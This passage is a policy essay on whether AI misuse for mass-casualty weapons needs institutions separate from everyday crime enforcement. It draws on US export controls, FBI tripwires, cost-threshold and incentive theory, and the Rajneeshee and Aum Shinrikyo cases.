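# Separate institutional tracks for everyday crime and mass-casualty threats, and whether AI needs them

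## The two tracks and how they came to be separate

Governments divide the work of protecting people from deliberate harm between two sets of institutions. Police forces, regulators, bank fraud teams and technology companies' abuse teams form the everyday-crime track, which manages frequent harms of limited size such as fraud, theft and extortion. Intelligence services, export-control offices and specialist units form the mass-casualty track, which works to prevent rare attacks that could kill very many people, above all attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, commonly called weapons of mass destruction (WMD).

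Advanced AI systems can be misused on both sides of this division. One general-purpose model can help a fraudster write convincing letters to pensioners and help a would-be mass killer with the science of a weapon, and both requests reach the same company through the same service. Should the same institutions deal with both? One possible answer is a dedicated track for catastrophic misuse of AI, with its own staff, budget, legal powers and measure of success. Something similar has been tried with WMD since 1945, though the separation was never as clear in practice as on an organisation chart.

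### What distinguishes the tracks

Five features set them apart.

| Feature | Everyday-crime track | Mass-casualty track |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of cases | Constant, so that staff can count, compare and learn | Very few real attempts, among many hoaxes |
| Worst single case | Usually a ruined household or firm | Thousands of deaths |
| Who bears the loss | The victim, then often a bank or insurer | The public at large, and nobody can make the loss good |
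| Main tool | Prosecution and reimbursement after the event | Intelligence, and denial of materials and knowledge beforehand |
| Measure of success | Losses at a tolerable level | No attack at all |

How each track measures success shapes many of its other habits. The FBI said in an early version of its *Weapons of Mass Destruction* web page that there was "no room for failure", because even one incident could be catastrophic. Fraud teams don't work to that standard, because a bank can let some fraudulent payments through, refund the customers and still consider the year a success.

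Real attempts are rare, but people on the mass-casualty track still have plenty of work. The FBI had nearly 1,000 WMD investigations open in October 2007, according to *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Weapons of Mass Destruction Coordinator Program* (2009), a Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General audit of the bureau's field staff for such cases. That figure includes threats and hoaxes as well as actual or attempted possession, with no breakdown, so it cannot be used as a count of serious plots. On a late-2018 version of its *Weapons of Mass Destruction* page, the FBI complained that the volume of hoaxes drew police away from real threats.

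US criminal law defines "WMD" far more broadly than common speech does. The statute covers bombs, grenades and mines as well as poisons, disease organisms and dangerous radiation. National policy limits the term to materials and devices that could kill or seriously injure a significant number of people. The FBI's 2018 list of recent WMD news included a felon in Sitka, Alaska, charged over a pipe bomb, and a North Carolina man who had sought radioactive material for a murder for hire. Neither case threatened a city, so totals of "WMD prosecutions" are a poor guide to how often anyone tries to kill on a large scale.

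### Control of knowledge and goods

In the United States, the mass-casualty track began with control over knowledge. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a legal category of "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission decided was safe to publish. This information was secret by default, without an official having to classify it. The penalties applied to anyone who held such data, "lawfully or unlawfully". A person who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it. A person who disclosed it with only reason to believe that it would harm the country or give a foreign nation an advantage could face up to ten years in prison.

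Much of this continued wartime practice. *Security Classification of Information*, a history of US secrecy rules, describes how Congress moved control of atomic energy from the Army to the five-member civilian Commission and kept the strict information controls of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs. But the act also gave the Commission the government's fissionable material and atomic facilities, and required anyone making or exporting atomic equipment to get a licence from it. One civilian body now controlled both the knowledge and the material, an arrangement that had no equivalent in ordinary policing.

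Export controls added a second instrument by requiring a government licence before specified goods, software or knowledge may pass to foreign countries or persons. The American controls began for reasons other than preventing mass killing. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) traces them to 1940, when Congress let the President control exports of military equipment. It explains that Congress kept the controls after the war mainly because foreign demand was pushing up prices at home. The Export Control Act of 1949 then gave them three purposes that still underlie the system: protecting the domestic economy, furthering foreign policy and guarding national security. In the same year, the United States and its main European allies set up a coordinating committee, CoCom, to align their restrictions on trade with the Soviet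 bloc. In 1951 Congress made compliance with US controls a condition of foreign aid.

Licensing lets the state step in before the goods move. An official can refuse a licence without proving that the buyer has committed a crime or intends one. That is a large advantage when the worst case is a harm nobody can compensate. Licensing also puts costs on honest trade, and the Congressional Research Service warns that where foreign sellers offer the same technology, controls can be ineffective and can put US firms at a disadvantage.

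Licensing was never the job of a single office, either. In the current US system, the Commerce Department licenses dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications, the State Department licenses munitions, and the Treasury administers sanctions. The Defense Department reviews applications that the others send it, and the Justice and Homeland Security departments handle criminal enforcement. "Track" is therefore shorthand for several offices with a common aim.

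India's nuclear test of May 1974 showed how much this still depended on what other sellers did. Canada had supplied the reactor that helped produce the plutonium, and Washington had made heavy water available, as the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* recounts. Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, chose a low-visibility meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states over a large public conference. The resulting group was at first known as the "London Club", according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?*, and it adopted a list of items whose export should trigger safeguards.

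The group's later steps show how hard it was to keep its lists current with the market. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *The History of the NSG*, the group published its first guidelines in 1978 and decided in 1992 to cover dual-use equipment. In 2004 the members agreed that national law should require authorisation even for an unlisted item if it is or may be intended for use in connection with a nuclear explosive. Because this "catch-all" rule made control depend on the purpose of a sale as well as the item sold, sellers could no longer rely on the list alone, and governments needed information about buyers.

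Controls on chemical and biological goods developed in a similar way. In early 1984 a UN team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had bought at least some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. Several countries introduced their own controls, but according to the Australia Group's account of its history, these were not uniform and people soon tried to get round them. Australia proposed that these countries harmonise their licensing, which led to the founding of the Australia Group, an informal, voluntary arrangement, in 1985. Its participants now include 42 countries and the European Union, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance*. Its stated targets include non-state groups as well as governments.

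Terrorist and criminal buyers were a secondary concern in 1949, but in April 2004 UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliged every state to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors and to keep domestic controls, including export controls, over related materials. This partly filled the gap left by voluntary clubs, which bind only their members.

### Search teams, coordinators and tripwires

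Licences and secrecy laws are no help once someone claims to have a weapon. In May 1974 the FBI received a letter threatening to detonate a nuclear bomb somewhere in Boston unless the sender was paid $200,000. *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996* (Richelson, 2009) describes a rushed response in which officials told William Chambers, a physicist at Los Alamos, to assemble scientists and technicians and search for the device. That November the Atomic Energy Commission gave its Nevada office standing responsibility for finding lost or stolen nuclear weapons and material and for responding to bomb threats. The office set up the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST).

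NEST brought scientific skill that no police force had, and it established a division of labour with the police. In November 1975 an extortionist signing himself "Fision" wrote to the president of Union Oil of California, claiming to have hidden a 20-kiloton device on company property. The FBI investigated the letter while NEST searched the sites. NEST found nothing, and the extortionist went to prison. Legally, both this case and the Boston one were attempts to get money by threats, an ordinary crime, and the physicists were called in only because of the claimed weapon.

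Between 1974 and 1996 NEST evaluated more than 100 threats and incidents and deployed for about a dozen. By 1996 it could send up to 600 people and more than 150 tons of equipment to a site, but its largest actual deployment had involved 45 people. These figures don't show whether the extra capacity was waste or insurance. The government at first kept the team's existence quiet, but stopped in 1977 because it had concluded that NEST would need to work with local police and political leaders.

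The Defense against Weapons of Mass Destruction Act of September 1996 also aimed at local reach. By the FBI's account, the act made the bureau one of several key agencies charged with protecting the country from a WMD attack, and much of the work was preparing local first responders. Around the same time, the FBI's headquarters unit for WMD asked every field division to appoint a special agent as WMD coordinator. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General notes that the divisions at first treated this as a side duty, with the coordinator serving as a "point person" for suspicious incidents and each division choosing whom to appoint and what to have them do.

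After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, the FBI reorganised. It formed a National Security Branch in September 2005 and added a WMD Directorate to it in July 2006. The directorate took over work that several investigative divisions had done before, so for the first time one FBI office was responsible for preventing, investigating and responding to WMD threats. It had sections for countermeasures, operations and intelligence. Vahid Majidi, its head in 2008, had previously run the chemistry division at Los Alamos.

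The directorate's most distinctive method is the tripwire, the FBI's word for a standing arrangement by which sellers, laboratories and others report suspicious approaches. A coordinator learns where the dangerous materials in the region are, who stores them and how they are transported, then visits the people who handle them, explains what a worrying purchase or enquiry might look like, and gives them a contact at the bureau. If a customer later behaves oddly, someone who would otherwise have ignored it may report it, and the coordinator decides whether to open a case. The visits range from hardware shops to research reactors. On its *Weapons of Mass Destruction* page in 2022, the FBI offered training videos for cashiers, university laboratory staff and radiation safety officers, and said it had coordinators in all 56 field offices.

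Unlike a licence, a tripwire doesn't require buyers to get permission, and most customers never notice it. It depends on the alertness and goodwill of people whose main job is something else, and on a coordinator who knows the territory. Auditors later found that the bureau often failed to meet this last condition. However, a tripwire can catch a domestic buyer of an uncontrolled product, whom no export office would see.

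### A partial separation

Police have had a legal role in catastrophic threats from the start, alongside spies and scientists. The same act that created restricted data gave the FBI, a police body, the job of investigating every violation and vetting the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people who would handle the secrets. The rule on violations survives in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, under which the FBI investigates all suspected criminal breaches of atomic energy law. The bureau is also the lead federal agency for WMD crimes in general.

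In *Testimony of Robert S. Mueller, III* (2006), Mueller, then the FBI's director, called the bureau a "dual law enforcement and intelligence agency". His organisation chart separated National Security from Criminal Investigations, but the casework he described involved both. In August 2005 prosecutors charged four men with plotting to attack military sites, Israeli government facilities and synagogues around Los Angeles. The first visible sign of the plot was a string of petrol station robberies, which the men committed to pay for the attacks and which led investigators to them. This was not a CBRN plot, and Mueller was listing the bureau's accomplishments for a Senate committee, so the case proves only that everyday crime and a planned attack can be linked. Still, it shows that strictly separating the two kinds of investigation would risk missing such links.

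Giving catastrophic threats "their own track" therefore involves several decisions. Governments have decided separately whether to split off staff, money, legal powers and data, and have ended up with different combinations.

Staffing is the most visible of these. NEST had its own mission but borrowed its people, who kept their jobs in weapons design or health physics and agreed to deploy in a crisis. The practice has lasted, and the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA celebrating 50 years of the Nuclear Emergency Support Team* (2024) describes many of the team's experts as volunteers or "dual-hatted" employees with other day jobs. By contrast, the FBI asked its field divisions in April 2008 to make the coordinator's post full-time.

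That request would have taken an agent away from other work in each division, so headquarters offered many of them a centrally funded position as a replacement. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General describes this offer as an encouragement to comply. In this case, separate funding made separate staff possible. Other arrangements place much of the burden on private parties. Exporters lose sales when a licensing office refuses them, and a tripwire depends on the attention of employees at shops and laboratories.

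Legal powers can differ even where the investigators are the same people. The atomic secrets cases that FBI agents pursued under the 1946 act involved special offences and penalties, and prosecutions for breaking the secrecy rules could begin only at the Attorney General's express direction. Separate staff can also work without separate legal powers. NEST had its own specialists and equipment but left the criminal investigation to the FBI. Export licensing officials can refuse a licence, a power the police lack, but FBI agents still work on violations. Mueller counted as a counterintelligence success the conviction of a man who had conspired to send night-vision equipment to Taiwan without a licence.

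Data is the hardest of the four to see on an organisation chart. Restricted data was an attempt to wall off knowledge completely. The FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces, which put local police officers and federal agents on the same cases, moved towards sharing it. The number of task forces grew from 35 to 101 between 2001 and 2006, and thousands of local and state officers received security clearances to see the material. At the national level, member agencies gained access to the FBI's investigative database and opened their own in return, as far as the law allowed. These agencies had quite different missions, but they could use the bureau's records only for counterterrorism investigations.

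## What economic and statistical theory says about separating the tasks

A bank that gets an alert about a payment and an agency that gets one about a possible poison plot must both decide whether to act on a doubtful alarm. Statisticians have a formula for that decision, and economists have models of how people divide their effort when an employer gives them two tasks. Some of this work supports separate tracks for everyday crime and mass-casualty threats, and some of it counts against them.

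### When an alarm is worth investigating

Suppose an alert has probability p of pointing to a real threat. If the agency investigates and the person is innocent, it has wasted an amount C. If it does nothing and the threat is real, the public suffers a loss L. Averaged over many such alerts, investigating wastes (1 − p) × C and doing nothing costs p × L. The agency should therefore investigate when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

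p > C / (C + L)

Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive this threshold for computer programs that sort cases into two classes. In one of their examples, missing an airline passenger who is carrying a bomb is far worse than searching an innocent one.

Suppose a needless check costs a bank 10 dollars and a missed fraud costs it 200. The bank should then check any transaction with more than about a 5% chance of being fraudulent (10/210). If a needless investigation of a suspected mass-casualty plot costs 50,000 dollars and a successful attack costs 10 billion (also invented figures), the threshold drops to about 1 in 200,000. An agency using that threshold would be right to open cases that will almost certainly come to nothing. A fraud team that checked transactions at the same odds would spend about 2 million dollars for each 200-dollar fraud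 it stopped.

The formula assumes that an investigation averts the loss. If investigators would stop only one in ten of the plots they investigate, the expected loss averted falls from 10 billion dollars to 1 billion, and the threshold rises to about 1 in 20,000. The threshold also depends on whose losses L includes. A company that would pay only 1 billion of the 10 billion, because it would go bankrupt or the law caps its liability, has the same threshold, so it would drop many alerts that the public would want somebody to follow up. This is a reason to fund follow-up with public money or require it by law, whichever track handles the alerts.

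A low threshold produces many false alarms when the population is large. An online service might have 100 million users, exactly one of whom is planning a mass killing. A detector that caught 99% of plotters and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else would be remarkably good, but it would still flag about 100,000 innocent people. The chance that any one flagged user was the plotter would be about 1 in 101,000.

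That is above the threshold of 1 in 200,000, so by the formula the agency should investigate everyone on the list. This would cost about $5 billion and save an expected $9.9 billion (99% of $10 billion). But it would mean about a hundred times as many cases as the FBI's whole WMD caseload of October 2007, nearly all of them involving people who had done nothing. A judge would be unlikely to grant a search warrant on such odds, so investigators would need other powers or methods that require no warrant.

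If specialists then read each flagged case as a second filter, and clear 99% of the innocent people but never the real plotter, the numbers change as follows.

| | Investigate every flagged user | Investigate after the specialist filter |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people investigated | About 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| Cost of false alarms | About $5 billion | About $50 million |
| Chance that a given suspect is the plotter | About 1 in 101,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

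The filter saves 4.95 billion dollars in needless investigations. Leaving aside the specialists' salaries, it is therefore worth having even if they wrongly clear the plotter up to half the time.

Doctors face a similar choice between treating a patient, ordering a test and doing nothing. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), a paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should do nothing below the "testing" threshold, treat at once above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test first in between. The same reasoning applies to the specialist filter. Suppose a review costs 100 dollars per case and the specialists wrongly clear one real plotter in ten. Then an alert is worth reviewing once the probability of a real plotter passes about 1 in 15 million, and worth investigating immediately once it passes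 about 1 in 20,000. The flagged user's probability, 1 in 101,000, is between the two, so the specialists should review the case first.

People with scientific training do have an advantage here, because a fraud analyst can't easily judge whether a question about a toxin is a step towards a weapon. The physicists of the Nuclear Emergency Search Team did this kind of sorting when they evaluated bomb threats and deployed for only a few of them.

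These calculations depend on the base rate, the share of real plotters in the population. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows how to adjust a program's estimates for a population that has a different base rate but otherwise contains the same kinds of people. In effect, the estimated odds change in proportion to the population's odds. Suppose a program trained on equal numbers of plotters and innocent people gives one user a 99% chance of being a plotter. If only one user in 100 million is a plotter, the same evidence supports a probability of about one in a million, which is too low to justify a 50,000-dollar investigation. Real plotters are also so few that nobody could train such a program well, or check that it catches 99% of them.

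So far, none of this requires two institutions. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank decides whether to approve card payments. It gains 20 dollars by refusing a fraudulent payment, loses 20 by refusing a legitimate one, loses the full amount if it approves a fraud, and earns 2% on an honest sale. With those figures, the bank should refuse a 200-dollar payment once the chance of fraud passes about 10%, but a 5,000-dollar payment once it passes a little over 2%. One program can apply both thresholds. In principle, one office could also act on payment fraud when its probability reaches 5% and on poison plots when theirs reaches 1 in 200,000. The harder problem is whether its staff would keep spending time on the plots.

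### Rewards and uncountable work

The standard economic model of this problem is in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). An employer wants a worker to divide effort between several tasks but can observe only imperfect measures of some of the results. The worker, who dislikes risk, decides how to split the effort and receives a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises with measured results. In one of their examples, a teacher paid according to pupils' test scores may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

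The same reasoning applies to a hypothetical police agency where an officer is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary, and the chief wants 30 hours spent on fraud and 10 on looking for signs of a mass-casualty plot. The chief can count closed fraud cases but can't count plots that never happened. If the chief pays even a small bonus for each closed fraud case, the officer does best by spending all 40 hours on fraud, since an hour spent looking for plots is just as tiring and earns nothing extra. Without the bonus, the officer has no reason to prefer either task and will follow the chief's instructions. So Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a flat salary can be the best contract even when part of the work is easy to measure.

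That result is extreme because the two tasks compete for exactly the same effort. In a more general version, where the employer can measure only task 1, the best bonus for that task is:

bonus = (B₁ − B₂ × K₁₂/K₂₂) / (1 + r × σ² × (K₁₁ − K₁₂²/K₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. K₁₁ and K₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and K₁₂ describes how far work on one task makes the other more burdensome. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the amount of measurement error. The term subtracted in the numerator is the damage that the bonus does to the unmeasured task. If that task is valuable enough, this term can reduce the bonus to zero, even when task 1 is measured perfectly.

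An employer can also redesign the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider how to divide many small tasks between two equally able workers. They find that one person should be responsible for each task, and that one worker should get the hard-to-measure tasks and the other the easy-to-measure ones. The employer can then strongly reward the easy-to-measure work without drawing anyone away from the hard-to-measure work. This is the main theoretical argument for a dedicated track. Fraud teams could have targets for losses and closed cases, while separate staff on fixed salaries watched for plots. The FBI's 2008 request that its WMD coordinators work full-time follows the same logic.

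This kind of separation also has drawbacks. In the model, the worker with the hard-to-measure tasks receives weaker rewards and works less hard than the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer who can't measure performance should restrict a worker's outside activities more tightly, and they offer this as an explanation for the rigid rules of bureaucracies. A mass-casualty track designed this way would probably be rule-bound and not very energetic, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was doing its job.

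Biber's *Too Many Things to Do* draws on this literature to argue that US federal agencies systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. Better measurement might help, but Biber expects an agency's mission, its past habits and the professional outlook of its staff to be obstacles in many cases.

Many officials never receive a bonus, but they care about promotion and their next job. *The economics of career concerns, part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) models officials with this motive. In the model, multiple missions weaken officials' incentives, especially when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders aren't sure which ones the agency is really pursuing. Specialisation strengthens the incentives. By this reasoning, an official who works only on chemical weapons has more to gain from doing that work well than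 one who also works on bank fraud.

However, an office's reputation depends on what others can see. In a quiet year, an excellent plot-prevention office and a negligent one both report no attacks. Managers could count exercises or visits to chemical suppliers instead, but staff would then have a reason to make more visits whether or not they were useful. A focused mission removes the competition from fraud work but doesn't solve this measurement problem.

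*Intelligence Failures* (Garicano and Posner, 2005) applies organisational economics to two American failures: not preventing the attacks of September 2001, and mistakenly believing that Saddam Hussein had kept weapons of mass destruction. It links the first to poor information sharing among agencies, and it links incompatible missions inside the FBI to weak intelligence work. It associates centralised intelligence with better sharing but also with more herding, in which analysts follow one another's conclusions instead of checking them. Herding is the obvious worry in the Iraq case, so an arrangement that would have helped in 2001 could have made the error over Iraq worse.

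### When the evidence is in different places

*Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015), a survey of the economic research, sorts failures into two kinds. Sometimes people don't want to act in the organisation's interests, and sometimes they lack the information to do so. Separating jobs can fix bad incentives but make it harder for people to get the information they need, which can do very great harm.

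Suppose that 1 person in 10 million is planning a mass killing and that three warning signs exist: an odd purchase of chemicals, a payment with a stolen card, and a series of worrying questions to an AI model. Suppose also that every plotter shows all three signs, while each sign appears independently in 1% of innocent people. Each sign multiplies the odds that a person is a plotter by 100. Someone who knows of one sign should put the chance at about 1 in 100,000, someone who knows of two at about 1 in 1,000, and someone who knows of all three at about 1 in 11.

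A population of 100 million would contain ten plotters. The chemical seller, the bank and the AI company would each have a list of the ten plotters and about a million innocent people. Anyone who could compare the three lists would find about 110 names on all of them. At 50,000 dollars for each needless investigation, false alarms would cost about 50 billion dollars if the agency investigated everyone on one list, and about 5 million if it investigated only the names on all three. That saving is larger than any improvement in specialist skill is likely to produce.

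This is a serious argument against strict separation, because a bank's fraud team would normally handle the stolen card in the example. Two further difficulties follow from the theory described above.

Separate tracks need a threshold for referring cases from one to the other. If the fraud team refers only cases that meet its own standard of 5%, it will never refer a person with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a mass killer, even though the mass-casualty track needs to combine that signal with others. The threshold has to reflect the consequences of referral decisions for the receiving track, which the fraud team doesn't bear.

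The other is that referring cases is itself hard to measure. A fraud analyst judged on losses prevented gets no credit for passing on a strange purchase that almost certainly means nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict too few referrals even with a dedicated track, because the analyst stays in the everyday-crime track with the same targets. Somebody would have to pay for the analyst's time or make referral a duty.

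The example also overstates the benefit of pooling, because real warning signs are seldom independent. A chemistry student may buy reagents and ask an AI model about toxic compounds for the same innocent reason. If the second and third signs each only double the odds once the first is known, the probability given all three is about 1 in 25,000 instead of 1 in 11. Elkan discusses this error in "naive Bayesian" classifiers, programs that treat each piece of evidence as independent within each class. Their probability estimates are usually too extreme, but they tend to rank cases in the right order. An agency could therefore trust pooled signals more for choosing which cases to read first than for deciding how sure to be about any of them. Elkan recommends choosing the cut-off by testing on known cases, which suits a bank with thousands of past frauds much better than an office that has seen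 hardly any real plots.

Pooling also doesn't require a single institution, only a way to tell that three records concern the same person and an estimate of how much each sign should raise suspicion. A fraud team could supply both while keeping its own staff and targets. But somebody must be allowed to compare lists made up almost entirely of innocent people. The choice between a company, an intelligence service and a new body for this role is a question of institutional design, and the answer doesn't follow from the formula.

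### More guards, less security

Two tracks with overlapping duties might back each other up. If each misses one plot in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if they also rely on the same detector, and it fails to register one plot in twenty, both tracks will miss all of those plots as well as one in a hundred of the rest. The combined failure rate then rises to about 6%, which removes most of the benefit of the second track.

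After the attacks of September 2001, emergency efforts began to deploy more security forces at US nuclear facilities, and experts testifying to Congress called for more guards and patrols. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan described three ways a larger force could make a site less secure. One failure can defeat several layers of protection at once, which engineers call a common-mode error. Guards may shirk because they expect others to do the work. An organisation that feels safer may take more risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

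An insider among the guards is an example of the first danger. If each guard had, hypothetically, a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to help an attacker, a force of ten would have about a 1% chance of containing at least one such person, and a force of a hundred would have nearly a 10% chance. Whether the larger force makes the site less safe depends on how much damage one insider can do and how much the other guards can prevent.

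*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's three ideas in a computer simulation of a simple security system and found support for two. Common-mode error made adding guards backfire. Shirking wasted resources and worsened the effect of common-mode error, while overcompensation did not make the system backfire. A simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not that any real nuclear site has so many guards that adding another would do harm.

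Sagan's critics thought he took the argument too far. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, replied that redundancy as Sagan discussed it was "of little relevance" to nuclear security, and recommended an approach based on assessing the risks of terrorism. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, was more sympathetic, suggesting that a bigger force could also weaken guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. He cited interviews as some evidence of such effects at US commercial nuclear plants. But in his view the arguments prove only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

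Bunn's reading seems the right one to apply to the two tracks, which differ in many ways from guards at a fence. A dedicated AI track could suffer from all three of Sagan's problems. Fraud and abuse teams might stop looking for plots because specialists now exist, and a company might release a riskier model because it trusts the specialists to catch any misuse. A shared weakness is the most plausible of the three problems, since both tracks would probably depend on the same AI company's detectors and records. A second office that reads the same alerts adds much less protection than one with its own sources.

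### Conditions and magnitudes

Models of this sort can identify when separation helps. An important condition is that the two kinds of work compete. For simplicity, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of job design lets the employer group tasks at will and treats every task as a rival for the worker's attention. They write that it "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed". If fraud work instead makes it easier to spot plots, perhaps because investigators get to know the banks and shops that notice odd customers, then K₁₂ in their formula is negative. Rewarding fraud work then helps with both tasks, and splitting them loses that benefit.

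In the example with 100 million users, investigating every flagged person paid off because there was one plotter among them. With one plotter per billion users, the expected saving falls to about 1 billion dollars, while the investigations still cost 5 billion. Ling and Sheng point out that base rates and costs are interchangeable in this kind of calculation, so doubling the number of plotters has the same effect as doubling the loss from an attack. An official who wants a larger programme can therefore argue for a higher estimate of either, and nobody has the data to refute it.

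Having specialists filter the alerts first and then investigating the remaining thousand people would still break even with nearly 200 times fewer plotters than the example assumes, provided the specialists recognise the real plotter and their own pay is left out. Specialist review can therefore be justified even when the threat is very poorly understood, whereas investigating every alert can't be justified if the assumed number of plotters is ten times too high.

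According to the documentation for scikit-learn, a software library for machine learning, a user can in theory set the threshold directly from the costs if the model's probabilities are accurate and the data are representative and plentiful. A bank's fraud team can check its figures against millions of past payments and may meet those conditions, but an office that watches for mass killings can't meet them. Research on organisations also has limits. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) says it offers useful generalisations about trade-offs but no "ready-made instructions" for making improvements in analysis last. Theory also can't establish how often signs of a real plot appear in ordinary crime records, and so how much separating the tracks would hide. The only evidence on that is the history of actual plots and how they came to light.

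## Case histories and counts of how mass-casualty plots came to light

The first evidence of mass-casualty plots has reached different kinds of institutions. A health department had it in Oregon in 1984, and several local police forces had it in Japan before 1995. Intelligence services were the first to notice the nuclear supply network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. Researchers have also counted the first clues in many less famous American plots, which gives a rough idea of how often ordinary policing comes across evidence of one.

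### Poisoned salad bars in Oregon

In September 1984 people in The Dalles, an Oregon town of about 10,500, began falling ill with salmonella poisoning after eating in local restaurants. Followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a commune on a ranch in the region, had contaminated the salad bars. They hoped to win control of Wasco County in that autumn's elections, and their leaders reasoned that sick residents would not vote. The outbreak made 751 people ill but killed nobody, according to the medical review *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025).

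Public-health officials saw the first signs and moved quickly. Doctors identified the bacterium within four days of the first reports. The local health department had begun an inquiry by 17 September, the authorities closed every salad bar in town on 25 September, and the federal Centers for Disease Control came to help. *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997), the scientific account in the medical journal *JAMA*, describes cohort and case-control studies of restaurant customers and employees. Such studies compare what ill and healthy people ate, so they can trace an illness to a salad bar but can't show how the bacteria got there.

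In November 1984 the investigators blamed improper food handling, although some of their own findings did not fit that explanation well. The contaminated item differed between restaurants, yet the bacteria seemed to have a single origin. Takeaway customers did not get sick, and neither did guests at private banquets in the same restaurants, who had eaten the same food from the same staff.

Other people also had some of the evidence. Bill Hulse, a county judge, had spent four days in hospital after drinking water on a visit to the commune in August. The county clerk had seen the group bus in more than 3,500 homeless people to register as voters, and she halted registration in October. A medical supplier had sold the bacteria to the commune's medical corporation. The sale was legal, and a customer with two clinics and a laboratory would hardly have looked suspicious, so even if the supplier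 had been asked to report suspicious orders, it might not have reported this one.

James Weaver, a congressman from Oregon who worked for neither track, connected the evidence. On 28 February 1985 he told the House of Representatives that the circumstances pointed to sabotage, and he called for a criminal investigation. He cited the commune's laboratory, the officials who had fallen ill after visiting the commune, and the hostile remarks of Rajneesh's secretary, Ma Anand Sheela. Critics called him paranoid and prejudiced. Within about a year the commune was collapsing under several criminal inquiries, and some members confessed to the poisonings. State investigators and the FBI found the laboratory and a vial of bacteria that matched the outbreak strain. Sheela pleaded guilty in April 1986.

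The health officials' mistake was understandable. Salmonella outbreaks are common, and Turner and colleagues cite an estimate that biological attacks make up only 0.02% of all recorded terrorist attacks, so an investigator who always blames poor food handling will nearly always be right. But the officials had evidence that would have interested a detective, and for months nobody treated it as evidence of a crime. The officials also had limited powers. A health department can get a salad bar closed, but searching a ranch for proof of a crime requires police and usually a warrant.

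A dedicated track might have helped by giving someone the job of asking whether the outbreak was deliberate. But the confessions came from criminal investigations into the commune, which are everyday-crime work. The case supports a better link between health officials and detectives at least as strongly as it supports a new institution.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the Japanese police

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that expected an apocalypse, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Unlike the Oregon health officials, the Japanese police had known for years that something was wrong with the group.

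In November 1989, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for families trying to get relatives out of the cult, along with his wife and baby son. There was a cult badge in the family's flat, but Kanagawa police treated the case as a disappearance. In the summer of 1993, neighbours of a cult building in Tokyo complained to local officials about a foul smell. The cult was trying to spread anthrax from the roof, but the attempt failed so completely that nobody recognised it until after the cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway.

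In June 1994 a cloud of sarin killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto, in Nagano prefecture. Police focused on a local man who had reported the poisoning and whose wife was among the worst injured. Weeks later, villagers near the Aum Shinrikyo cult's compound in Yamanashi prefecture complained of fumes, and police chemists eventually found sarin residue in the soil. The *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported this on 1 January 1995. At the end of February, cult members kidnapped a man in Tokyo whose sister had fled the cult. The kidnapping gave the Tokyo police a crime in their own jurisdiction, and they prepared to raid the cult's premises on 22 March. Japanese courts later found that the cult's leaders had ordered the attack on the Tokyo subway to disrupt the expected raids.

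So at least four police forces each had part of the evidence: a missing family, a poisoned neighbourhood, contaminated soil and a kidnapping. Each force worked largely within its own prefecture. In 1996 the Japanese parliament changed the police law to make it easier for forces to act across prefectural boundaries against organised crime, which suggests that lawmakers saw the boundaries as part of the failure.

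The police also had legal reasons for restraint. Aum had been a registered religious corporation since 1989 and readily sued its critics. Officials were wary of interfering with any religion because the Japanese state had persecuted religious groups before 1945. Making sarin was not a specific crime in Japan until parliament banned it in April 1995, a month after the attack, so a detective who suspected the cult of making it would have had to investigate some other offence.

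No national agency in Japan was responsible for the threat. The Public Security Intelligence Agency, the country's domestic security service, concentrated on communists and other political groups. Staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations studied the cult later in 1995 and found that American law enforcement and intelligence agencies had not seen it as a danger before the attack, although the cult had an office in New York and bought equipment in the United States.

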